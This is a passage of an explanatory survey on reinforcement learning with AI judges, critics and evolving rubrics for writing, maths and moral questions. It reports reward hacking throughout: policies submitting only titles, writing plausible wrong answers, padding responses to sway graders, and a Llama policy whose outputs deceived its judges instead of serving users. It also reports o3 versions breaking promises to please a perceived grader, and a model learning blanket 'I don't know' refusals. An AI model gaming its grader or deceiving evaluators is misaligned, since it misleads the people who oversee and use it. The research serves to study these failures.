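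The researchers therefore reward a critic based on how the policy revises its draft after receiving the critique. Their judge, gpt-oss-120B, is given the instruction, draft, critique and revision. It scores whether the critique identifies a real and important weakness, whether the revision follows the critique, whether the revision improves the aspect that the critique targeted, and whether the critique and revision both stay faithful to the instruction. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, called TAIScore (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score), which is the only score used as the reward.

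During training, the critic writes four critiques of one draft, the policy revises the draft once for each, and GRPO compares the four scores. The draft and the policy are the same each time, so differences in score come mostly from the critiques. Rewarding only the quality of the revision would also reward a vague critique when the policy happened to improve the draft for other reasons, and rewarding only the critique would favour the redesign that Qwen3-8B couldn't carry out.

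The trained critic then helps to train the policy. An AI judge without access to the critiques selects revisions that are better than their drafts, and the policy learns from these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO makes the better text more likely relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model.

On WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 72.3 out of 100 before training. Training on revisions guided by an untrained gpt-oss-120B critic raised its score to 75.4, and using the 8-billion-parameter critic instead raised it to 76.0. Alternating between critic and policy training for three rounds, so that the critic could adapt to the improving policy, raised it to 76.7. In research reports, the share of reference key points supported rose from 71.9% to 73.5% with the large critic, 75.2% with the small one, and 76.1% with alternating training.

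Part of the reason that the small critic won is that the large one helped so little. The researchers also had Qwen3-8B revise its WritingBench drafts without any training of its own:

- With no critique, its score rose by 0.97 points.
- With gpt-oss-120B's critiques, it rose by 1.49.
- With the trained critic's critiques, it rose by 2.78.
- With critiques that the trained critic had written for other drafts, it rose by 0.55.

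The last result shows that the content of the critiques mattered, since critiques in the same style but about the wrong draft led to a worse result than no critiques. The writer that the critic had trained with also mattered. A critic trained to help the smaller Qwen3-4B brought Qwen3-8B to only 75.1 after DPO, slightly below the result with the untrained 120-billion-parameter critic.

However, gpt-oss-120B supplied all the scores used to train the small critic, so the small critic had learned from the large model's judgment of which critiques worked. The researchers didn't train gpt-oss-120B as a critic in the same way, and it might have done better if they had.

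Three university students also compared answers to 50 WritingBench prompts without knowing which system wrote each one. By majority vote, they preferred the policy trained with the small critic to the untrained policy 42 times to 3, with 5 ties. They preferred it to the policy trained with the large critic 35 times to 7. Readers' preferences are close to a direct measure of quality for a love poem, but a student's preference is weaker evidence that the content is right in WritingBench tasks such as an academic report on quantum computing.

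Critiques can also help when every answer in a group fails. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called GOLF. For open-ended tasks, an answer gets a reward of 1 if the judge prefers it to GPT-4o's reference answer, and 0 otherwise. If eight answers all get 0, their average is also 0, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

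GOLF puts the failed answers and the judge's critiques of them into one long prompt and asks the policy to write new answers. If any of these succeeds, it replaces one of the failures in the original group. With one success in a group of eight, the average reward is 1/8. GOLF subtracts this average from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so the successful answer has an advantage of 7/8 and each failure has −1/8. The update makes the policy more likely to write the successful answer when it sees only the original question.

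Pooling failures is useful because different attempts can get different things right. One failed objection to the Aunt Dahlia argument might attack the right premise for a bad reason, while another picks the wrong premise but explains how a premise can hide an "ought". A model that sees both could combine their good parts. GOLF reports that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model worse at refining its own answers, so it also rewards the policy for writing good revisions.

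Training with GOLF on 7,500 chat prompts raised Llama-3.1-8B's average across five benchmarks of chat and creative writing from 24.3 to 50.2. The best competing method, which gave the policy critiques but did not pool its failed attempts, reached 40.9. Nearly half of GOLF's lead came from one measure, a win rate adjusted for answer length. The lead was much smaller for Qwen3-8B, which rose from 54.0 to 69.3 with GOLF and to 67.1 with the best competitor. These scores are each method's best result, which probably inflates them all a little.

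GOLF had a clearer advantage in training speed. On three of the benchmarks, it matched the final result of a policy trained without critiques in fewer than half as many steps.

### Rubrics that change during training

Better critiques don't fix a reward that the policy can exploit. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Evaluative Thinking*, trained a small model to write argumentative essays, using an expert-written rubric and a 72-billion-parameter judge. The policy learned to submit only a title, such as "Robots and the Future of Humanity: A Dilemma of Progress and Responsibility", and the judge often gave these titles 4 or 5 points out of 5. Two repeat runs also failed, but they used the same random seed, so they are weaker evidence than runs with new seeds would be. With the same rubric and a judge less than half the size, the policy wrote good essays, so a larger judge isn't always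 harder to exploit.

In Meta Policy Optimization, a second model revises the rubric during training. For essays, it does this after every ten batches. It reads a sample of prompts and answers, along with the current rubric and the judge's scores, and looks for answers the judge has scored wrongly and loopholes the policy may be using. Then it adds criteria, examples and finer point scales, and merges its suggestions into one new rubric. Policies trained this way sometimes produced titles, very short answers or answers in Chinese, but the revisions corrected these problems.

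The rubrics became stricter as well as longer. When Kim and colleagues scored the same essays with early and late versions, the essays generally got higher marks with the early ones. Most of the meaningful changes came in the first five to ten of the 40 revisions.

GPT-4o compared the finished essays in pairs, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. With the 72-billion-parameter judge, the policy trained on the evolving rubric scored 1244, compared with 1111 for a policy trained on the unrevised starting rubric, 889 for the untrained model and 706 for the title-writing policy. The 133-point lead over the starting rubric corresponds to winning about 68% of comparisons. In a separate comparison, the evolving rubric beat one that researchers had refined by hand over more than 60 training runs by 61 points, which corresponds to winning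 about 59% of the time.

The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a model that starts out better may gain less. There is also some reason to doubt GPT-4o's evaluations. On summaries of US bills, it preferred a policy trained with a fixed rubric that it had helped write, even though the policy trained with the evolving rubric produced summaries that shared more wording with human ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have favoured its own criteria. But a rubric made with GPT-4o's help did poorly on the essays, so self-preference can't fully explain the results.

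*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* trains the rubric writer, rewarding it when its criteria lead a frozen judge to rank two answers correctly. The paper reports that a judge with only 0.6 billion parameters provided a useful training signal. However, the answer pairs come from the policy's own output, so the method still needs some way of knowing which answer is better.

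In a September 2026 research post, *Towards RL for Superhuman Text*, Meta described a method that assumes an expert's text is better than a model's. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news article about the post, the team removed sections such as the abstract or introduction from published computer-science papers and had models write replacements of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 then compared each replacement with the original and preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each task, the AI-written section scored higher every time.

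*Aligning Autoresearch* reports the same bias against expert writing. A preference for the AI section isn't always an error, since a model could write a clearer abstract than a busy researcher. But Meta found faults in the rubrics, which penalised authors for deliberate omissions and rewarded models for breadth and surface fluency.

Meta's method, reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics (RL-XAR), revises the instructions for writing rubrics until the expert sections score higher. In a preliminary test, the expert sections trailed by 4.2 points on papers held out from the revisions. After seven rounds, they led by 2.76 points. The team then trained a policy on the new rubrics, looked for weaknesses in its writing, and repeated the process.

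Qwen3.5-27B was trained with rewards from a larger Qwen model, and GPT-5.6 scored the results on a scale where human writing counts as 10. After two rounds of training, the policy scored 9.60 for paper sections on the least favourable of three learned rubrics. Its score for stories rose from 2.8 to 8.2, compared with 6.8 for the best frontier model tested. Its score for Wikipedia articles rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, well below GPT-5.6's 7.9. Meta attributes this partly to the limits of the Qwen judge.

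The human check consisted of 38 blind judgments. In 18 of them, researchers compared versions of sections from their own papers and preferred the trained policy's version to the untrained one's 16 times to 2. In the other 20, readers preferred the trained policy's stories 19 times to 1. These margins are too large to attribute to chance, and authors know what their own introductions should say. But both tests compared the policy only with its untrained version, so they don't show that people would rate its sections nearly as highly as the experts', even though a score of 9.60 might suggest this.

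That score is hard to interpret because Meta chose rubrics that ranked experts above models. Such rubrics may reward any trait that distinguishes human writing from a model's, including traits that don't make a section better. Novaknown reports that Meta itself considers the rubrics potentially biased towards its own policy. Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced that the team had "solved the AI slop problem", but the Wikipedia result alone makes that claim too strong.

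The assumption that experts write better also can't settle conceptual questions on which experts disagree. A published defence of utilitarianism and a published attack on it would both count as expert writing. A policy trained with rubrics built from them might learn how philosophers argue, but it couldn't learn from those rubrics which of the two was right.

### Moral verdicts

Two experiments compared trained policies with human moral verdicts, and they point in opposite directions.

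Kim and colleagues trained their policy on anecdotes about real-life moral conflicts. The judge scored only the quality of the policy's reasoning, without using the community's verdicts on them. Accuracy against those verdicts still rose, from 33.8% for the untrained model to 63.8% after training with a fixed rubric and 68.6% with an evolving one.

This test is useful because its measure comes from people and is separate from the reward. But the verdicts are binary, so the untrained model did much worse than guessing. If each of its answers contained a verdict, reversing every one would have scored 66.2%. Most of the first gain could therefore come from the model no longer strongly favouring one verdict, or from answering in the required format. The further 4.8 points from the evolving rubric are better evidence of improvement. However, the labels are imbalanced, so a model could also gain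 by favouring the more common verdict.

Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues (2026), in *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, found that AI feedback erased earlier gains. They used ETHICS, a benchmark of short, human-labelled moral scenarios grouped under commonsense morality, virtue ethics, justice, deontology and utilitarianism. For each group, they fine-tuned an older model, Flan-T5-XL, on labelled examples, then applied two versions of reinforcement learning. One used a small reward model trained on Gemini 1.5 Pro's preferences between written justifications, and the other took its rewards directly from an open-weight model, GPT-OSS.

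Fine-tuning raised accuracy in four of the five groups. The largest credible gain was in virtue ethics, from 55.5% to 78.6%. Utilitarianism rose from 33.3% to 96.9%, but an answer's position in the data revealed its label. Deontology fell from 51.2% to 48.5%. After reinforcement learning, accuracy in every group was within 1.6 points of the untrained model's. Virtue ethics fell back to about 56%, and deontology recovered slightly.

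Other measures did rise. The trained reward models preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to the untrained model's 69% to 83% of the time, and they became better at distinguishing between justifications. The second result needs caution because, in virtue ethics and justice, the reward models usually preferred the justification labelled as worse. Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues noticed that these justifications were more detailed and reported inverted accuracies of 71.1% and 93.8%. By the original labels, the justice model was right only about 6% of the time.

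The researchers blame reward hacking and a policy too weak to meet the reward models' standards. But in all five groups, the reward models preferred the fine-tuned answers to those of the policy trained on their rewards, by narrow margins in two groups and wide ones in three. That looks more like failed optimisation than reward hacking, because a policy that hacks its reward gets a higher reward.

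The experiment is weak evidence against AI feedback on ethics in general, because the fine-tuned model had learned from human labels, while the AI judges rewarded justifications. Flan-T5-XL is also far behind current models. The experiment does show that a policy may not learn from a reward model even when that model is highly accurate on fixed pairs.

### Who judged the gains

The table collects the main results. The last column shows whether the evaluator was independent of the reward.

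| Method and policy | Task | Compared with | Result | Who judged | Independent of the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAIScore critic, Qwen3-8B | Writing | Untrained policy | Preferred 42–3, with 5 ties | Three students, blind | Yes |
| TAIScore with alternating training, Qwen3-8B | Writing | Untrained policy | 72.3 → 76.7 out of 100 | WritingBench's evaluator | Separate AI judge |
| TAIScore with alternating training, Qwen3-8B | Research reports | Untrained policy | Key points supported: 71.9% → 76.1% | GPT-4.1-mini | Separate AI judge |
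| GOLF, Llama-3.1-8B | Chat and creative writing | Best competing method | 50.2 against 40.9 | GPT-4o | Partly: GPT-4o wrote the reference answers |
| GOLF, Qwen3-8B | Chat and creative writing | Best competing method | 69.3 against 67.1 | GPT-4o | Partly, for the same reason |
| Meta Policy Optimization, Qwen2-1.5B | Essays | Fixed starting rubric | Elo 1244 against 1111 | GPT-4o | Separate AI judge |
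| Meta Policy Optimization, Qwen2-1.5B | Moral verdicts | Fixed starting rubric | 68.6% against 63.8% | Human labels | Yes |
| RL-XAR, Qwen3.5-27B | Paper sections | Untrained policy | Preferred 16–2 | Researchers, on their own papers | Yes, but not of the project |
| RL-XAR, Qwen3.5-27B | Stories | Untrained policy | Preferred 19–1 | Blind readers | Yes |
| RL-XAR, Qwen3.5-27B | Wikipedia articles | Untrained policy | 2.7 → 4.0 (human = 10) | GPT-5.6 with Meta's rubrics | No: separate judge, but Meta's own rubrics |
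| RLAIF with a trained reward model, Flan-T5-XL | Virtue ethics verdicts | Fine-tuned policy | 78.6% → 56.4% | Human labels | Yes |

Using a separate AI judge rules out that a policy has merely learned one model's quirks. It is less protection against preferences that many models share, such as the preference for AI-written paper sections that both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 showed. TAIScore reports that when Opus 4.8 rescored 800 of its critique-and-revision pairs, it agreed with gpt-oss-120B on 77.9% of the comparisons where neither judge gave a tie. TAIScore takes this as a sign that the reward doesn't depend much on one judge, but the same agreement could appear if the two judges shared some mistakes.

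High scores can hide other losses. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) examined a policy at the point in training where a gold-standard judge rated it highest, and in one setup, 94% of its outputs began with the same line. A judge that reads one answer at a time cannot detect this repetition, but someone who used the model every day would notice it.

Relative percentages can also make a gain sound larger than it is. *Rubrics as Rewards* reports a relative improvement of up to 28% on a medical benchmark over a policy trained on plain numerical ratings. The scores were 0.319 and 0.249, a difference of 0.07. That may still be valuable in medicine, but the higher score is far below the maximum. GOLF's headline improvement of 22.7% is also relative and corresponds to a lead of 9.3 points on Llama. Its lead on Qwen was 2.2 points.

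### Training and conceptual arguments

The table has no row for conceptual arguments because none of these experiments trained a policy to write them and then had experts rate the results. The training run that the LMCA team proposed could show a real gain only if experts rated the new arguments without knowing which model wrote them, since the judge's own scores would rise even if the arguments didn't improve. The closest task in the table is essay writing, where GPT-4o assessed general quality rather than whether the arguments were sound.

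In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (September 2026) did measure argument-rating skill after training. They wanted to make models cautious about gambling with their own resources, in the hope that a misaligned but risk-averse AI would accept a modest payment for cooperating with people rather than risk rebelling. They wrote short constitutions describing such a character and put them in the prompt of a frozen copy of each model. They then trained a second copy to write like the first without the constitution in its prompt.

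To check for side effects, Gemma and Qwen models rated human-written critiques from LMCA before and after training. The gap between their ratings and the experts' was largely unchanged. This is unsurprising, because the training didn't teach the models to judge arguments or use rewards from an AI judge. The result suggests that developers can adjust a model's character without making it a worse judge, but it doesn't show whether AI feedback would make a model a better one.

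The models' answers to philosophical questions did shift. After training, all four models agreed somewhat less often with evidential decision theory, which recommends leaving the smaller prize in Newcomb's problem. Three of them agreed more often with causal decision theory, which recommends taking both prizes. Dhoot and colleagues think a small move in this direction suits a risk-averse agent. However, a policy trained on conceptual questions can change its conclusions without getting any better at assessing the arguments for them.

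## Does an AI judge reward plausible answers over correct ones?

AI judges reward both plausible and correct answers, but their approval tends to depend less on correctness as training continues. In experiments on school maths, judges came to accept nearly all of a policy's answers while its accuracy stayed flat. Judges that reason before scoring are harder to exploit, though one policy trained with such a judge produced answers that misled the much stronger model used to measure its quality. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models, and much of it from tasks with an answer key, so how far it applies to conceptual questions is partly guesswork.

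### Picking the best of sixteen answers

An invented example shows how the problem can arise. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of an answer's correctness and its style. Across a policy's answers, correctness and style are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 respectively. The policy generates 16 answers, and a developer keeps the highest-scoring one.

The variance of the score is $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the winning answer about 3.95 points above an average one. Correctness and style contribute to that lead in proportion to their variances:

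$$3.95 \times \tfrac{1}{5} \approx 0.79, \qquad 3.95 \times \tfrac{4}{5} \approx 3.16.$$

So the winner is more correct than an average answer, but four fifths of its lead is style.

Training can make this balance worse. Once a policy's answers to a question are always right or always wrong, they differ only in style, so the judge can select only for style. The second row of the table has half the spread in correctness, and the third is based on the assumption that better style tends to come with lower correctness.

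| Differences among the 16 answers | Gain in correctness | Gain in style |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations 1 and 2, independent | 0.79 | 3.16 |
| Standard deviations 0.5 and 2, independent | 0.21 | 3.43 |
| Standard deviations 1 and 2, correlation −0.6 | −0.22 | 3.07 |

On disputed questions, a judge that prefers confident answers could produce a correlation like that. Moonshot warned of such a preference in Kimi K2's critic. With these numbers, selection makes answers less correct whenever the correlation is below −0.5.

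AI judges can favor plausible answers over correct ones. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then judge them. Picking the program it rated highest, instead of one at random, raised the judge's approval rate from about 47% to 88%, but the share of programs that passed the problems' tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

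### Over-optimisation

Researchers measured this kind of effect before general-purpose AI judges became common. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a 6-billion-parameter model as a stand-in for human raters. The stand-in chose the better answer in each pair, and smaller reward models learned to predict its choices. When a policy trained on a reward model's scores, those scores went up, but the stand-in's scores rose at first and then fell. This is reward over-optimisation, which researchers often link to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

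For picking the best of many answers, the stand-in's score followed a simple curve,

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how much the policy's output differs from the starting model's. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. Larger reward models and more training data both raised the peak. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point did not, and had about the same effect as stopping early.

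Gao and colleagues also analysed the model in the sixteen-answer example, where the score is true quality plus independent noise. They point out that if quality and noise both follow bell curves, true quality keeps rising with the score, however slowly. The fall in quality they observed must therefore have another cause. Scores might be far too high more often than a bell curve allows, or the features that raise the score might start to reduce quality, as in the last row of the table.

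A recent follow-up asks how the amount of data limits what optimisation can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain in true quality cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality, $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so past some point a developer gains nothing by optimising harder without more data. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model supplying the labels, the square-root form fitted the results closely. Aouad and colleagues liken the whole process to choosing among draws from a bell curve with the help of noisy comparisons, which is nearly the sixteen-answer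 example.

Data raises this limit very slowly. To double it, the logarithm has to quadruple, so if $2pM$ is 1,000, it would have to grow to about a trillion. Expert labels are scarce for conceptual questions, but a judge may need fewer of them than the proof implies. The proof treats the quality of each answer as unrelated to the quality of every other, so a comparison provides no information about answers outside it. A judge that can already assess arguments to some extent can generalise much further, as the fine-tuned Qwen judge did when training on 262 rated critiques halved its ranking error.

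### A hidden answer key

In the main experiment, Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 school maths questions, judged them without an answer key, and learned by direct preference optimisation to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. It then repeated the process once. Zhou used the answer key only to measure accuracy, a check Zhou calls a hidden anchor. The model had to answer in a compact format with extended thinking switched off, which held its accuracy to about 20% and left many wrong answers that the judge could accept.

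On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94. Accuracy was 0.21 before training and 0.20 afterwards.

The paper's conclusion that a judge without an answer key scores plausibility rather than correctness is a bit too strong, because the judge's approval was at first weak evidence that an answer was right. It accepted about 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, so an accepted answer was right 28% of the time, compared with 21% for answers in general. After training, the judge accepted 91% of wrong answers, and its approval was almost no evidence of correctness. The wrong answers it accepted were neatly laid-out solutions with bad arithmetic, shorter than before, rather than crude tricks.

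How far a judge can overrate a policy depends on how often the policy is wrong. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects, then

$$\text{pass rate} - \text{accuracy} = (1-a)f - am \le 1-a.$$

An AI judge can overrate a policy that is right 20% of the time by up to 80 percentage points. When Zhou let the model reason in writing on a different set of maths problems, its accuracy was 84%, so the judge could overrate it by at most 16 points. After training, the judge overrated it by 9 points.

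Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. Zhou gave the answers to a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, which passed an answer only if all three accepted it. In the most favourable of three runs, the panel passed 55% of the wrong answers written after training, up from 44% before. The average after training was 65% over the three runs. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%, so the policy had learned to write wrong answers that all three judges accepted.

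In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) found a similar pattern using GRPO and separate judges that did not change during training. In 12 pairings of a small policy with a judge, average accuracy on new maths questions never rose by more than 0.04. The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. In one question, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, then wrote that they add up to 31. The right total is 41, but a judge with 7 billion parameters gave the answer a reward of 0.82 out of 1.

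Accuracy fell less with better judges. The smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% with a 1-billion-parameter judge but stayed at 33% with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Wang also found that errors learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, so exploits don't always work on other judges.

Flat accuracy counts less against AI judges because these policies had little room to improve under any reward. When Zhou rewarded exact matches with the answer key instead, accuracy rose by only 3 points. In Wang's version of this control, the larger policy gained about 5 points and the smaller one had no clear gain. The policy that Kenton and colleagues trained on a judge's verdicts had more room to improve, and it became more accurate before it got worse. Hacking also doesn't always occur. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model,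 the pass rate jumped in three of five runs.

Some studies also report lasting gains without an answer key. *Co-RL* (Li, 2026) trains several different models at once, each on rewards derived from the others, and reports average gains of 3.0% to 8.6% across seven text benchmarks. Li attributes the gains to the variety of the models, which reduces the errors they share. Zhou's panel also drew on three model families, so variety doesn't guarantee this result.

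### Making the judge answer first

A simple remedy for maths problems is to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. When Zhou only told the judge to recompute the answer and reject anything doubtful, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. That fell to 1.2% when the judge had to commit to an answer first, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout.

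A judge may accept "5 + 8 + 28 = 31" because each step looks sensible, but if it has already written 41 as its own answer, it has to notice the mismatch. If the judge's answer is independent of the policy's, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as a judge, so the limit was about 7%.

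The same model had scored only about 20% in the compact format, so as a judge it nearly had its own answer key. Committing to its own answer first did not help when the judge couldn't solve the problems. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge of computer programs, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, became slightly worse at judging. When Zhou used the judge's independent solutions as the reward, the false positives disappeared but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

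A judge of conceptual questions usually has no reliable answer to commit to. It could commit to a conclusion, such as that utilitarianism is false, but rewarding answers that match would train the policy to reproduce the judge's opinions. The guarantee also weakens as the judge becomes less reliable, since a judge that is right 60% of the time could still accept up to 40% of wrong answers. Even when experts agree, as they did about the Aunt Dahlia argument, there may be several good objections, and a judge that has committed to one might reject a better one.

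Smaller commitments might work. Before reading an objection to the Aunt Dahlia argument, a judge could record whether the premise about her belief is itself a moral claim. If it answered no, it would be less likely to accept that the premise contains an "ought". But Claude Opus 4 began by noting that this premise describes what someone believes, and still went wrong. The commitment has to address the exact point the objection depends on, and choosing that point requires some understanding of the argument. Zhou proposes having judges commit to a rubric for open-ended answers, but leaves this to future work. It would probably help least with disputes like the one about the person born without legs, where careful readers would commit to very different answers.

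### Judges that reason before scoring

Wang's judges had to answer yes or no immediately. Liu and colleagues tested whether a judge that reasons first is safer to train on. They had gpt-oss-120b, their gold-standard judge, score about 164,000 answers to a broad range of requests, then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce those scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning. The researchers then trained policies on each judge's scores and had the gold-standard judge rate the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

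All the policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually hacked the reward. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their gold-standard scores fell. A larger judge raised the peak gold-standard score and delayed the fall, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, but didn't prevent it. Giving the judge a rubric that the gold-standard judge had written for each prompt didn't prevent the fall either.

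A judge's accuracy on fixed answers did not predict how highly the gold-standard judge rated the policies trained with it. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold-standard judge slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (0.88 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but only the reasoning judge produced policies that the gold-standard judge rated highly. A low ranking error on LMCA may not predict these ratings any better.

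One possible explanation is that a judge that scores in a single step relies on features that happened to accompany good answers in its training data, and a policy can learn to produce those features without giving good answers. Written reasoning makes the judge check more of what the user asked for. But judges that learned to reason only through reinforcement learning, without the gold-standard judge's reasoning to imitate, were exploited much like the non-reasoning ones. Judges trained to reason briefly also gave worse results than those that wrote nearly 1,000 tokens per answer.

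When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the strongest policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, had largely stopped doing what users asked. Its outputs consistently contained material that served to convince a judge that the response was good, a pattern found in more than 100 examples. This material also deceived the gold-standard judge, which is why the scores were so high. Liu and colleagues reworded that judge's instructions to target the pattern, but it still failed to detect the deception.

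The outputs also deceived a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compared them with a baseline model's answers, the policy won 89.6% of the time, which put this small model ahead of Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. A version trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers won 90.8% of the time.

A person reading these outputs would probably have noticed the problem at once. The result casts some doubt on every gain measured only by an AI judge, including many reported for stories, essays and chat. The reasoning judges may also have seemed successful partly because they learned the gold-standard judge's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning. Outputs that fooled these smaller judges would then be likely to fool the larger gold-standard judge too.

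### What a policy inherits from its judge

A judge's mistakes do more harm if their effects spread beyond the questions used in training. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 training runs. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered short factual questions or replied "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected reward only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

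Verdicts on single answers had little effect on other questions. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy memorised it for that question, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Even when the grader was the answer key or a far stronger model, training corrected only about one in a hundred answers to new questions.

Rejecting correct answers to one kind of question did make a model refuse other questions of that kind. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the capitals of 187 former states, such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia, that did not appear in the training questions. The 750 training questions included 12 about other former states that it answered correctly, but a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model replied "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 capitals, though it still answered for present-day countries. When Yue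 and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it hadn't forgotten them.

The judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but its strict setting accepted only answers rated above 98%. The policy learned a rule for the whole category from this narrow rejection.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied another set of verdicts and changed only those on the 12 answers. The model refused 5% of the unseen capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when it rejected them. A majority vote of five judges caused the same kind of loss, because the judges tended to reject the same answers. Someone monitoring only overall accuracy and the rate of "I don't know" would have missed this loss.

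In all eight runs that tested this, models trained with graders that rewarded length also gave longer answers to new questions.

Yue and Vance studied short factual answers, and it is unknown whether the same division holds for arguments. If it does, a judge's mistake about one premise of one argument would do little harm, but a slight bias against thought experiments could teach a policy to stop using them. That would make the failed objection to the Aunt Dahlia argument more worrying, because a policy could reuse it against almost any moral argument.

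Their best alternative to a judge also doesn't transfer easily to tasks such as essay writing. They sampled 32 answers from the untrained model and treated the most common one as correct if at least 20 samples agreed. On average, this matched training with the answer key to within 0.2 points out of 100, and the model kept about nine in ten of the capitals. But the method requires counting identical answers, and essays on the same question are almost never identical.

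### Learning what the grader likes

Even a judge that can see the correct answer may be swayed by presentation. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accident during 16 training runs that combined several kinds of reward. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on questions with GPT-4o grading its answers. GPT-4o had the correct answers in its prompt. After about 400 steps, the model's judged accuracy on a separate quiz began to rise, going from about 5% to about 95%. On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, the judge marked 31.3% of the model's responses correct, but only 6.7% contained the right answer. The model had learned to write longer responses with headings, bullet points and invented sections of context.

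Su then had GPT-4o add similar formatting to other models' answers without changing their content, and in most cases their scores rose by 7 to 13 points. Su later did many more runs with a much shorter grading prompt, and the problem didn't reappear. But the other 15 runs with the original prompt had also looked normal, so this is weak evidence that the new prompt fixed it.

A model's judgment of its own answers may drift if it has no criteria to follow. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a 2-billion-parameter model chose its own reward, from 0 to 9, after each answer. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts, mostly questions about AI and the model itself, with some moral dilemmas. The runs produced very different characters, including a Party loyalist, a lover of the universe and a writer of hyphenated nonsense. One praised its own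 answer as "a full Band 10/10". Zhong calls this a toy project, and a larger model with a rubric would probably behave less erratically. Still, some of the prompts were open questions of the kind a developer might want to use self-reward for.

A policy could discover what its grader rewards by trial and error, but it might also learn to infer what the grader prefers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader preferred one coding style and that users or developers preferred another. The other copy learned the reverse. If a model follows the grader, the two copies should write code in opposite styles.

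The later versions followed what the grader seemed to reward more than the earlier ones did, even at the expense of honesty. A late version was much more likely to break a promise in order to finish a task when the grader seemed to reward finishing at any cost. In another test, a late version answered 4 to a request for a random odd number that came with stray text suggesting that a grader rewarded even ones.

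These versions of o3 were not products, and the effect may depend on the model or how it was trained. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) offers a mathematical framework for finding which training pressures make traits like this more common.

If a policy trained on conceptual questions is reward-seeking, a more accurate judge would help only while the policy believes that judge is grading it. A policy that thinks its reader favours one school of ethics might write a good argument for that school and a different argument for another reader.

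### From school maths to philosophy

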